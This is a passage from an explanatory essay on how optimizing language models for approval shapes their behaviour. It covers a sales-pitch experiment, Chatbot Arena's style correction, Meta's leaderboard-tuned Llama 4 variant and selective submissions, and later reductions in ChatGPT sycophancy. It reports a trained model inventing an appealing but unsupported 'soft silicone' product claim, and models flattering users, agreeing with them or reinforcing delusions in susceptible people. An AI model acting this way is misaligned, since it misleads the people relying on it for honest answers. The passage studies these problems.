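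El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This confirms that the simulated buyers' preferences roughly matched people's. It doesn't show that the misleading claims won people over, and most of the extra appeal must have come from something else in the writing. Only 2.6% of the pitches were misleading, and even if all of those had won instead of half, the win rate would have risen by only 1.3 points.

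The clearest example of superficial appeal in the experiment is a pitch for a watch case. After training, the model described the case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A buyer who liked the sound of silicone but received plastic would judge the pitch differently. The simulated audience never received the product, so this kind of disappointment couldn't count against later pitches.

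### Votes on a leaderboard

Real people vote on public leaderboards, but they too judge each answer before they have used it. In August 2024, the people who run Chatbot Arena tried to measure how much presentation influenced the votes. They added each answer's length, headings, bold phrases and lists to the formula that turns votes into a ranking. Length had the largest effect. With these features held constant, some small models with a polished style, such as GPT-4o mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

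Voters therefore rewarded length and formatting, but even after the correction for both, their votes favoured models that did well on tests of ability. The correction may go too far, because a longer answer sometimes wins by including a step that the shorter one lacks, and a formula that counts only words doesn't distinguish that step from padding.

The developer decides how strongly to optimize for this preference. In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models with a high score on the leaderboard, by then called LMArena. An experimental chat version had earned that score and second place with long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. When the site tested the version Meta released, it ranked about 32nd. Voters' taste gave the experimental version its high rank, but Meta had created that version by tuning a model for conversation, then submitted it to the leaderboard.

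*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper from the same month, described a further advantage for large companies. Meta tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. A company could publish the result of its best variant and withdraw the rest, which can raise its published score by chance alone. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The surrogate selector for music overrated the tunes it scored highest for the same reason.

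LMArena disputed several of the paper's figures. It replied that its scores came from real votes and that testing several variants helped developers find the one people preferred. Both sides can be right. If the variants really differ, picking the winner gives voters a model that is better by their own standard, and new votes after release will gradually remove the part of its score that came from luck. But more votes can't correct for what voters fail to notice.

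### Friendlier and less agreeable

Newer models suggest that sycophancy need not keep increasing for as long as users have a say. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, gives OpenAI's estimate that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but outside researchers have also found improvement. A study from the City University of New York and King's College London reported that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

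The developer brought this about after public complaints, press reports and lawsuits had made flattery a liability for the company. It didn't come from users clicking on franker answers. OpenAI said after the April rollback that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let poor behaviour block a launch even if live tests looked good. Some users helped by criticising the model, but their criticism reached the company separately from the ratings and return visits that had favoured HH.

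A model with a low average on such a test might still single out a few susceptible users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, and ordinary test questions would not reveal it. Agreement may also have become harder to spot. For TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*, a journalist told ChatGPT in one conversation that social media had made people happier and in another that it had made them lonelier. ChatGPT qualified both claims, but it began by agreeing with only part of the first and "broadly" with the second. It may have leaned slightly toward the user, or the second claim may have better evidence. A proper test would repeat this with many claims whose truth is known.

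Users also reward competence, and the GPT-4o story contains some evidence of this. Every candidate in the April live test had already scored well on intelligence, so users were choosing among capable models. After such a filter, their choices will always seem to depend on manner, even if they also value competence. Approval should work best where users can check the result themselves, as with code that has to run, and worst for advice about a quarrel, where the other person isn't there to give their side.

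Warmth and agreement may be easier to separate than they appeared in GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 has some of the personality that GPT-4o's admirers had asked for, yet the outside study found it much safer. If both reports are accurate, the link between appealing warmth and harmful agreement was partly an accident of how OpenAI trained GPT-4o, and different training could weaken it. But the admirers told the Wall Street Journal that the newer models felt more distant, and some of what they missed may have been the agreement.
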